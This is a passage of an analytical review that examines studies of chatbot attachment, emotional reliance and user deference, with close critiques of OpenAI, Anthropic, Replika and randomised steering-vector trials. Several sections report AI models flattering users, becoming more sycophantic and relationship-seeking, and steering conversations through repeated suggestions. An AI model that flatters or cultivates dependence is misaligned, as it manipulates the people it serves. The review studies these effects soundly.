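OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the most widely quoted prevalence figure. The company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Platformer calculated that this was 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

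OpenAI first wrote a guide that separates healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside mental health experts reviewed the guide's definitions, and OpenAI then used a detection system to estimate how often the signs appeared in real traffic. OpenAI gives no error rates for this system in its announcement, but explains that finding a useful share of real cases means tolerating some false positives.

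If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary users, two-thirds of the 1.2 million would be counted by mistake. It would also miss people who never mention their attachment, so the true number could be higher or lower. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but this was about whether the model's replies were appropriate, not whether a user was attached.

Together, the two percentages suggest that if the flagged users sent as many messages as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages would show attachment. If they sent five times as many, about 4% would. So even these users may have spent most of their time with ChatGPT on other things.

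A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people appear each week. If they do, the yearly figure is also close to 0.15%, but if new people keep replacing them, it could be several times higher. The weekly figure isn't comparable with the roughly 0.28% of Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe attachment, because theirs is a share of conversations rather than people and is based on a different set of rules.

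### Testing models for emotional reliance

OpenAI also began testing its models for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 50.7% of replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 97.6% from the October version.

The improvement is probably real, but these scores exaggerate it. OpenAI built the test around difficult cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model with different weaknesses would tend to score higher on such cases even if it were no better overall. OpenAI's estimate from real traffic is more informative. It also showed a large improvement, with about 80% fewer replies falling short of the company's guidelines. Willison (2025) complained that the company disclosed "vanishingly little detail" about the tests' contents.

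Test results don't always match measurements from real use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test but better in early measurements with real users. The test conversations were typically very long and already contained bad replies from earlier models, so they showed how a model behaves after such replies.

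By August 2026, OpenAI was using simulated users who respond to what the model writes. It scored every reply in the conversation, while the earlier test scored only the last one, so the new figures aren't comparable with the 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not consider the difference statistically significant and saw no increase in bad replies in trials with real users. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on those tests and states that models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

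All of these scores describe the model's behaviour, so a chatbot that told the porter every night to ring a friend could pass the test each time, even if he stayed up until four talking to it.

### Benefits and harms among companion users

Users of companion chatbots report both benefits and harms. Dolan describes a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey shows that lonely people can find the app supportive, but not that it made them less lonely. Students who got nothing from it had probably stopped using it before the survey. Dolan also cites a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they tended to see AI as humanlike.

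Zhang and colleagues studied Character.AI users and found lower well-being among people who kept using chatbots intensively, whether for company or to disclose personal matters. They surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 about twelve months later. Heavier users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, and the researchers conclude that this mainly explains their lower well-being.

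The data support that conclusion only weakly. The estimated link through in-person contact was tiny, about −0.02 in standardised units. The direct link was −0.05 or −0.06, more than twice as large, although too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In-person contact may therefore explain only about a quarter of the association. The researchers measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends.

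By the follow-up, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but those who used it mainly for companionship were not. This fits poorly with the idea that companionship keeps people using chatbots. We can't tell from the study how many of those who continued had tried to stop.

Hwang and colleagues' work suggests that how users relate to a chatbot depends partly on the users themselves. They surveyed 303 companion users, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a chatbot that had no designed personality. How participants saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Similarly, in the ChatGPT trial, people who had used companion apps before ended up more dependent. High dependence scores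 among a product's users may therefore partly reflect who chooses it.

### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* disputes the labels many researchers use. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured. As Dolan reports, they found that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies didn't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They see a wide spectrum of involvement rather than a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

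The case for defining addiction strictly is strong, because someone who relies on a chatbot for reassurance hasn't necessarily lost control of the habit, let it crowd out the rest of life or continued despite harm. If researchers call all such reliance addiction, they will treat the nurse and the porter as the same case. The two main scales in the ChatGPT trial have this weakness, because many people with mild feelings and no impairment can raise the average slightly.

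But the review doesn't show that attachment and addiction are absent. It describes its set of studies as non-exhaustive, and the set had to be reconstructed after the original search records were lost. It covers work up to 2025 and includes physical robots, which differ greatly from current chatbots. Studies that didn't measure failed attempts to stop can't show that there were none. People can also be harmed without meeting the criteria for a disorder, and emotional dependence, as defined here, requires only need and distress.

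To show that people are attached to a chatbot, researchers would have to test all four functions of attachment. They could record whom people contact when something upsetting happens, including whether they choose the chatbot when a trusted friend is available. They would also need to show that access to the chatbot makes people more willing to try difficult things, since ordinary liking or habit could explain much of the other evidence.

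The most useful evidence on addiction would come from following people over months. Researchers could ask users whether they intend to cut down, then check their actual use. Sleep records, work attendance and reports from family members could show impairment without relying on the user's own account. Clinical interviews could help separate a chatbot problem from pre-existing depression or anxiety. To test whether time spent with a chatbot itself causes harm, researchers could randomly assign some willing heavy users to a daily limit.

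*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team studying court documents and simulated conversations for early signs of unhealthy attachment. Court cases arise after something has gone wrong, so they can suggest which signs to look for but can't show how often the same signs appear in people who come to no harm.

The most direct test would be to pay consenting users to give up their chatbot for a week and ask about their mood several times a day. A second group would give up something equally convenient, such as a music app, and a third would switch to a different chatbot. If the first group suffered no more than the people who lost their music, they were probably missing a convenience. If they suffered much more, but the people who switched chatbots did not, that would suggest dependence on chatbots without attachment to a particular one. People at risk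 of a crisis could not safely take part, so researchers would have to study them through unplanned outages.

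## Following users across time and model releases

Claims that people are deferring more to chatbots, or growing more attached to them, are about changes over months or years, far longer than the few hours an outage lasts. The chatbots also change over that time. If the tenant asked her question again a year later, a newer model would probably answer it, and it might ask about the deadline or express even more concern for her. She might react differently because she had changed, because the model had changed, or both.

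### New users or changed users

To track a trend, researchers need a measure that stays the same and users who are comparable from one date to the next. An average over everyone on a service fails the second requirement. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 users ask it to make decisions for them in January. By June another 100 people have joined, and 30 of them do this too. The share has doubled from 10% to 20%, even though the original users behave as they did in January.

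Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, and also collected the full histories of 11,905 people who had apparently started using it then. In the daily samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while requests to generate text almost doubled, from 6% to 12%. Users' sentences also grew longer. Individual histories changed much less. For instance, a person's sentences lengthened by only 6–10% between the first and last quarters of their history, about a third of the change in the daily samples. Most of the trend came from people who joined later and used Copilot differently from the start. The heaviest users also differed from others in their earliest conversations, so practice did not cause the difference.

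The study covers tasks and wording but doesn't measure deference. Someone could ask the same kinds of question for six months while becoming more willing to accept the answers. But the result is a good reason to doubt claims that people have changed when the evidence is an average across whoever was using a service at the time.

### Three hundred donated ChatGPT histories

Karnam and colleagues assembled the longest detailed record of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Their 300 participants requested their own data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it to the study. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The donated data contain 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns, each turn being one user message and its reply. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026, but the researchers calculated trends only for January 2023 to October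 2025, when enough participants were active.

People wrote most of these messages before they knew a researcher would read them. That is an advantage over public collections such as WildChat, whose users agree in advance to share their conversations. GPT-4o labelled messages from the whole period by the same rules, which keeps the measure fixed, although the model made a fair number of mistakes.

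| What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| User messages that anthropomorphise ChatGPT | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| ChatGPT replies with humanlike wording | About 30% (mid-2024) | About 60% (late 2025) |
| Participants with at least one companion turn in a month | About 40% (May 2024) | Nearly 70% (mid-2025) |
| Companion turns, as an average share of each participant's turns | 5.7% (May 2024) | 9.1% (mid-2025) |
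| Participants who disclosed personal data | 60–70% (before GPT-4o) | Over 90% |
| Conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | About 11% (before GPT-4o) | Almost 50% |

The first row is weak evidence about whether users came to see more of a mind in ChatGPT, even though it appears to show that they did not. Of the messages that GPT-4o flagged, 71.7% contained second-person words such as "you" or "your", and others contained "please", slang or a greeting. "Can you fix this formula?" therefore counts as anthropomorphism, although it wouldn't count under the stricter codebook that Yan and colleagues wrote for mind attribution. A person who thought of ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023 and as a friend in 2025 could have typed "you" equally often in both years.

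The rules for ChatGPT's replies were also broad. About two-thirds of the flagged replies contained first-person pronouns or other claims to personhood, so many may have contained little more than "I can help with that". Just over a third expressed an internal state, such as being glad, and 9% included attempts to build a relationship, such as expressing sympathy for the user's troubles. Even so, the share of flagged replies doubled while the rules stayed the same. A shift in topics is unlikely to explain the increase, because the rate was similar across topics. Karnam and colleagues conclude that the conversations became more humanlike because the model changed, which seems right, at least for the wording.

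The companion figures are harder to interpret. GPT-4o classified ChatGPT's role in each turn as an advisor above the user, an assistant below the user, or a companion on a more equal footing. Advisor turns made up 47.6%, assistant turns 38.1% and companion turns 14.2%. The rise from 40% to nearly 70% of participants with at least one companion turn depends partly on how much people chat. If every turn had a 5% chance of being a companion turn, someone who sent 10 messages in a month would have a 40% chance of at least one, and someone who sent 23 would have a 69% chance. The increase in the average share of companion turns, from 5.7% to 9.1%, is better evidence that companion use grew because it doesn't have this problem.

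Companion use may have grown without more people feeling attached. Role-play made up 43% of companion conversations and mental health 24%. Role-play's share of all conversations nearly tripled between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so some of the new companions may have been characters in stories. GPT-4o also came with better voice features, and 35% of spoken turns were companionable, compared with 14% of other turns. People may have talked to ChatGPT more sociably because they were talking aloud. Advisor use, the role closest to deference, was already common, with more than 80% of participants having at least one such turn every month.

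Even these histories don't fully distinguish changes in users' behavior from the arrival of new users. The average participant's history spanned 714 days, but the trends cover almost three years, so many of the people included in the 2025 figures were absent from the early ones. The researchers could check this by recalculating each trend using only participants who were active throughout. The entry rules also excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon stopped using it.

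The donors' topics rose on an index of diversity from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, which Karnam and colleagues read as a possible sign of growing reliance. The Copilot users, however, covered 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the end of their histories than at the start. The two products differ, and GPT-4o could do more than its predecessors, which may explain some of the contrast. But the index also tends to rise when people hold more conversations. Someone with three conversations in a month can't score above 1.1, even if each is on a different topic.

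### Following a suggestion

In the donated histories, the share of conversations in which the user followed a suggestion rose from 11% to almost 50%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the unit is conversations or turns, but conversations are more plausible because 57.1% of turns contained no suggestion. The rise alone does not show that people became four times as willing to follow suggestions.

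A user can follow a suggestion only if the model makes one. Over the whole period, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and declined one in 24.6%, so ChatGPT made suggestions in 42.9% of turns and users followed 43% of those suggestions. To show that people had become more willing to follow suggestions, the researchers would need to show that this share rose over time. The rise in followed suggestions isn't enough, because ChatGPT also made suggestions more often after the release of GPT-4o.

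The share of conversations in which users follow a suggestion can rise sharply just because the model makes more suggestions. Suppose users always have an independent 43% chance of following each suggestion. At first, the model makes a single suggestion in a quarter of conversations, so users follow a suggestion in about 11% of all conversations. Later, it makes three suggestions in 60% of conversations. The chance that a user follows at least one of three is 1 − 0.57³, or about 81%, so the share of conversations with a followed suggestion rises to about 49%.

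Following a suggestion is also a broad measure of being led, because the researchers counted any reply in which the user took up a follow-up question or supplied information that ChatGPT had asked for. A traveller who answers "Leeds" when ChatGPT asks which city she is leaving from counts as following a suggestion, though she hasn't deferred to it on anything. A student who accepts an offer to turn his notes into a table also counts, but he probably just wants the table.

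The differences between roles suggest that the measure captures something other than deference. Users followed suggestions in 42% of companion conversations and 34% of assistant conversations, but in only 25% of advisor conversations, where ChatGPT was supposed to have higher standing than the user. In more than half of the advisor conversations, users turned down every suggestion it made. People may want an advisor's answer but not the offer of further help at the end.

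It would still be useful to know where the suggestions lead, because a model that ends every reply with a question can steer a conversation a long way through small steps that the user accepts one at a time. Conversations in which users followed suggestions grew longer after GPT-4o. But longer conversations also give users more chances to follow one, so the causation may run in both directions.

### Five hundred thousand rated Claude conversations

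Sharma and colleagues looked for trends over time in their measures, including authority projection, attachment and reliance. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so they used conversations that people had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which it keeps longer. They sampled 563,612 of these, roughly 43,000 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and fewer for November, and labelled them with the same instructions as the December 2025 sample.

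Moderate and severe distortion potential became more common over the year, as did the amplifying factors, with a sharp rise around June 2025. All the rates stayed below 10%. Vulnerability grew most, and by November 2025 the judge rated it moderate in about 4% of interactions. Authority projection, attachment and reliance rose less. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief rose to about 1% in August and then partly declined. These rates come from conversations that users chose to rate, so they aren't comparable with rates in ordinary traffic.

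The timing suggests that the new models contributed to the increase, because Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May. The distortion ratings depend partly on the chatbot's replies, so a more directive or flattering model would raise them even if users' messages stayed the same. But the increase built up over several months, and a new model alone should have produced a more sudden rise. Vulnerability ratings also rose, and the judge bases those on what users disclose about themselves, which suggests that the users or their messages had changed too.

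A shift towards riskier topics accounts for only part of the trend. The six subject areas with the most distortion potential took up a growing share of rated conversations, but the rates within those areas rose as well. Sharma and colleagues also consider whether people became more comfortable confiding in Claude, or whether more vulnerable people began leaving ratings. Their data doesn't follow individuals, so they can't separate these possibilities.

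They also suggest that the mix of rated conversations may have changed. As models improve, fewer people have broken code to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. The published ratings allow a rough estimate of how much this could explain. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. If that happened only because complaints about failed tasks disappeared, about 130 of every 1,000 ratings would have gone, and the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by about 15%. A pattern found in 4% of ratings would then appear in 4.6%, which is too small an increase to explain a doubling.

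Sharma and colleagues think several causes probably contributed to the rise, and they don't attribute it to any one of them. The data are reasonable evidence that these patterns became more common in rated Claude conversations, but poor evidence that the average Claude user became more deferential.

### Do people reward it?

If people prefer conversations in which the chatbot takes over, companies that train models on users' preferences could unintentionally make the pattern more common. The same ratings give some support to this worry. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of all rated interactions, and the rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. This held for all three kinds of distortion and in every subject area.

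Conversations in which someone had apparently adopted a false belief also scored above average. This is troubling because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to press thumbs down. Conversations with a regretted action scored well below average, but that finding is nearly circular because the judge looked for regret when applying the label.

Nobody saw a more restrained reply, so the ratings don't show that users would have liked one less. Someone who asks whether an apology to a sister sounds sincere may give a thumbs up because the answer was clear and quick. The researchers also found that mental-health conversations had more distortion potential in the months when they were more popular, with a correlation of 0.92, while the correlation for software development was −0.92. Any two quantities that both drift upwards over 14 months will be strongly correlated, so these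 figures are weak evidence of what people want.

In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues examined whether a preference model favoured disempowering replies. Developers often train a preference model to score replies by how much people are expected to like them, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over, and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a technique called best-of-N, they took N replies to a prompt, kept the one the preference model scored highest, and had another model judge whether it supported or resisted the user's distortion. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, these should have become more common among the selected replies as N increased.

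The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, made them neither much more nor much less common. Training a model with it would therefore be unlikely to cause a surge like the one in June 2025, or to correct one. This result applies to one preference model and to prompts the researchers had chosen because they were risky, and the researchers found their grading model inconsistent on some replies.

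One example shows why grading is difficult. An overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five writes, "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice, but adds that the user knows their situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, and the grader classed the first as disempowering. Yet it was probably reasonable for a tired user to let the assistant choose between lunch and the report.

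### The same prompts for a hundred models

The clearest way to find out how models have changed is to test them without users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored one reply from each model to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

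Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). That is nearly two points over two years, on a scale with a range of nine. Because the prompts and the scorer stayed the same, neither new users nor new topics can explain the rise.

However, the average gives every model equal weight, so a little-used model counts as much as the one behind ChatGPT. The trend in what people encountered could be steeper or shallower than the average suggests. If companies that favour warmer models released more of them in the later years, the average would also rise even if no company had changed its style. The data end in 2025, and newer models may not have continued the trend.

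Taken with the donated histories, these results are considerably stronger evidence that models changed than that users did. Two teams using different methods both found more humanlike behaviour in newer models. The way people addressed ChatGPT stayed about the same, the share of AIMS survey respondents who called existing AI sentient hardly changed, and companion use grew, possibly partly because of voice features and role-play. However, the public's metaphors for AI became more humanlike, at least until August 2024. Testing whether warmer models change the people who use them would require randomised trials.

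### When a company changes a model overnight

Sometimes a company changes or removes a model so suddenly that its users can't have changed much in the meantime. Researchers call this a natural experiment because it resembles an experiment but nobody designed it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o respond with what Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* calls "exaggerated flattery", and withdrew it within days. The same people therefore had the ordinary model both before and after the flattering one. If flattery makes people defer, they should have asked for more verdicts and disputed fewer of them during those days, then returned to their old habits.

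OpenAI could test this with its own logs, but outside researchers would struggle because the donated histories contain an average of about 120 conversations a day, or roughly 500 in four days. That is enough to detect a large change in something common, such as asking for advice. But if authority projection is about as rare in ChatGPT as in Claude, where the judge found it in about 1 conversation in 2,800, four days of donated conversations would probably contain no cases. Emotional dependence would also be unlikely to develop in four days.

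The best-studied event began in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for everyone. Companions that had returned their users' advances now said "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, propose that users grieved because they felt the original companion no longer existed. A researcher quoted in Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* likewise points to the sudden "corporate-sounding scripts", which users took for a change of personality.

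De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed active users, who felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend and expected to mourn it more than any other technology. The researchers recruited the 101 participants in the closeness survey from Reddit forums about Replika, so the results describe enthusiasts.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to the older model. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored access, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. One researcher read 1,482 of the posts and found that protesters described losing the model much as people describe the death of a friend. Posts under a protest hashtag can illustrate this grief, but they can't establish how common it was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

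De Freitas's team later compared the two events using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also increased, and people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts about this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health.

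These are shares of posts, and an update also changes who posts. Suppose a forum receives 100 posts a day, of which 13 are negative. If 40 people who normally only read it each add an angry post, 53 of 140 posts are negative, or 38%. The negative share has then risen as much as it did in the Replika forum, although none of the regular posters has become unhappier. The 40 may be distressed, but the rise doesn't show that the update upset a quarter of users. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are a self-selecting group and that the analysis detects wording, not clinical conditions.

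Anger is also weaker evidence of attachment than grief. Erotic role-play was a paid feature of Replika, so some subscribers had lost a feature they had bought. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than warmth, and people who used ChatGPT for work had other reasons to complain. De Freitas and colleagues themselves mention New Coke, the 1985 recipe change that angered many customers who had no personal relationship with the drink.

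The August 2025 change helps distinguish attachment to a particular model from dependence on chatbots in general, because ChatGPT's users lost GPT-4o but still had a capable chatbot in GPT-5. People who wanted any chatbot for company could have carried on with GPT-5, so those who grieved were probably attached to GPT-4o or to a persona they had built with it. But without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the distress in these forums predated the change.

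Even a comparison group doesn't rule out every other explanation. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of other groups. The Replika users wrote increasingly about their relationships, but their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 18 active users of AI companions often said they had turned to them during a bereavement, a breakup or a lonely period. Those troubles could have led people to use an AI companion and also caused the signs of distress in their posts.

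Researchers will probably get more chances to study how users respond when a chatbot is discontinued. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts that companies will discontinue more companions as governments require protections for vulnerable users. Researchers could recruit users before an announced shutdown, measure their mood and habits, and compare them afterward with users of a chatbot that stayed the same.

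Counts of grieving posts may become a worse measure of attachment as users learn to prepare for model updates. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It found that people try to preserve a companion through updates by writing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another service. Someone who can quickly rebuild a companion may post less about losing it, even if they are as attached to it as before.

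## Experiments that change the model and watch the user

A survey might find that people with warm, chatty companion bots are more attached to them than people with businesslike assistants are to theirs. The warmth may have caused the attachment, or people who wanted a bond may have chosen the warm product. If researchers instead randomly assign each participant to one of the two chatbots, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, enthusiasm for AI and even traits nobody thought to ask about. As long as the same kinds of people drop out of each group, a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the chatbot.

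How researchers can interpret a difference between groups depends on what they compare. If one group gets a flattering chatbot and the other a harsh one, researchers can't tell which chatbot changed people. They need a group with no chatbot to see how either compares with not using one. A study with only two levels of warmth can't detect an effect that peaks between them. Duration also matters because an initial effect may fade within a month. Researchers have to assign how long people use the chatbot, which the OpenAI and MIT trial didn't do, and measure beliefs, feelings and actions separately.

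### A dial for relationship-seeking

In the most thorough trial of this kind, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to adjust how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. They chose this over written instructions such as "be warm" because users can get a model to ignore its instructions.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers before producing each word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the model's numbers at one of those layers. If the lists had only two numbers, the model's list at that layer might be (4, 7) and the vector might be (1, −2). Adding half of the vector gives (4.5, 6), and subtracting all of it gives (3, 9). The later layers work from the altered numbers, so the reply changes even though the user's message and the model's instructions stay the same.

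Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They used these to train a vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence.

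The researchers also simulated users who asked the model halfway through a conversation to change its manner, for instance to talk like a close friend. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. That test used doses of −1.5 and 1.5, stronger than any in the trial, so participants may have had more influence over the milder versions. At dose 0, with no steering, the model shifted about as much as the instructed ones, so the main analysis compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

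The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score on a standard test rose from 37% at dose −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Participants with a warmer model probably also got a more agreeable one, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreeableness.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, to talk with a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and half debated government policy. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session with the model and answered a final survey about a month later.

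| Participants' ratings, 0–100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| The AI understood me and I felt connected to it | +10.3 |
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings | +4.9 |
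| I wanted to consult the AI between sessions, or used what it told me | +2.7 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Users' engagement, attachment, sense that the model was a friend and wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The median model released in 2025 scored about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of 0.28. If other models follow the same curve, the general rise in relationship-seeking behaviour has been moving products towards the level at which these measures peak.

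In the first session, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation, but slightly more than half of the narrowing came from rising ratings of the cold versions, which gained 0.19 points a session while the warm versions lost 0.17. A company that tests two personalities in a single conversation will overestimate how much users prefer the warmer one.

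While liking declined, sadness at the end of the week grew by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and a little faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret the combination as "wanting" without "liking", a pattern psychologists know from addiction. The timing suggests a simpler explanation for much of the increase. Most of it came in week four, the last week, when "finished this week" meant losing the chatbot for good rather than for a weekend, and a job paying £12 an hour was ending too. These endings can't explain the 6-point difference between versions, since everyone faced them, but they weaken the case that attachment deepened steadily over the month.

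The same caution applies to the finding that 23% of participants showed "signals of dependency formation". This group included anyone whose sadness trended upwards while their liking trended downwards, however slightly. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 and whose liking fell from 80 to 78 would count. This pattern falls well short of emotional dependence, although relationship-seeking models did produce it in about one more person in every 23.

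The trial ended with a behavioural test in which participants learned that the servers were about to shut down and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Of those who had to choose, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest (66 against 36). But people with relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues say that participants were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but this is an odds ratio. If 44% is the rate after a month, it implies about 28% after one session, a smaller difference than "twice as likely" suggests. The researchers also didn't randomise people between the month-long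 and single-session studies.

That limitation also affects the result on consciousness. After a month of conversations, people with warmer models were more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious, while a single session had no significant effect. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief requires repeated exposure. However, the single-session group answered a month after its only conversation, while the others answered on their last day. One conversation might have shifted beliefs just as much, but only briefly. Either way, the trial found that an assistant's manner affected how real users attributed mind to AI, which studies with simulated users had given little reason to expect. Most participants still thought that AI was not truly conscious.

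A month of using relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on people's health. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, which excludes all but trivial effects. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warmer model, but this benefit also shrank. Those who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Their reliance on the chatbot was also 8.6 points higher, a difference about three times the effect of the model's warmth.

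### Personalised advice over five days

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot memory had little effect on attachment, but it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and slightly more conscious (4.5 points). Even among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with more relationship-seeking versions rated it 13 points more personalised.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a trial that focused on personalisation. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, habits and life. The control group's chatbot received no background information about the participant.

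Participants' closeness to the chatbot and willingness to take its advice rose every day, at about the same rate in all three groups. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose too. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but random assignment doesn't support it, because every group talked to the chatbot for five days. The study had no group that answered the same questions without talking to a chatbot, so part of the rise could come from participants getting used to the study.

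On the first day, the personalised groups were less ready to take advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap between the questionnaire group and the control group then narrowed by about half. Akbulut and colleagues note that both personalised chatbots had different written instructions from the control, and those may have made their advice less welcome. They also suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got acquainted, but this can't explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on day one.

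After the last conversation, participants did the over-reliance task. They had to list unusual uses for a household object with an AI's help, believing that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. Neither kind of personalisation led people to accept significantly more of these. The memory group did accept more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average.

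The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that memory made people more receptive without making them less careful. The memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, but the margin of error extends to about 0.5, which is as large as the increase in plausible suggestions accepted. An impossible use for a household object is also easier to recognise than a wrong deadline on a claim form, and a task about objects may not measure how much people trust a chatbot after talking to it about their marriage for a week.

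The trial's findings on disclosure also depended on the type of evidence. Participants in all groups reported equally deep and intimate conversations, but the number of pieces of personal information in their messages grew faster in the memory group. That group averaged 3.34, against 3.04 in the control group, though the difference between the averages narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. People may not notice that they are disclosing more, particularly when the chatbot brings up yesterday's quarrel and they add another detail. The count also differs from the self-reports because it measures quantity rather than intimacy. Someone who mentions four ordinary facts about a sister discloses more items than someone who admits to an affair, but has a less intimate conversation.

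### Humanlike design in six countries

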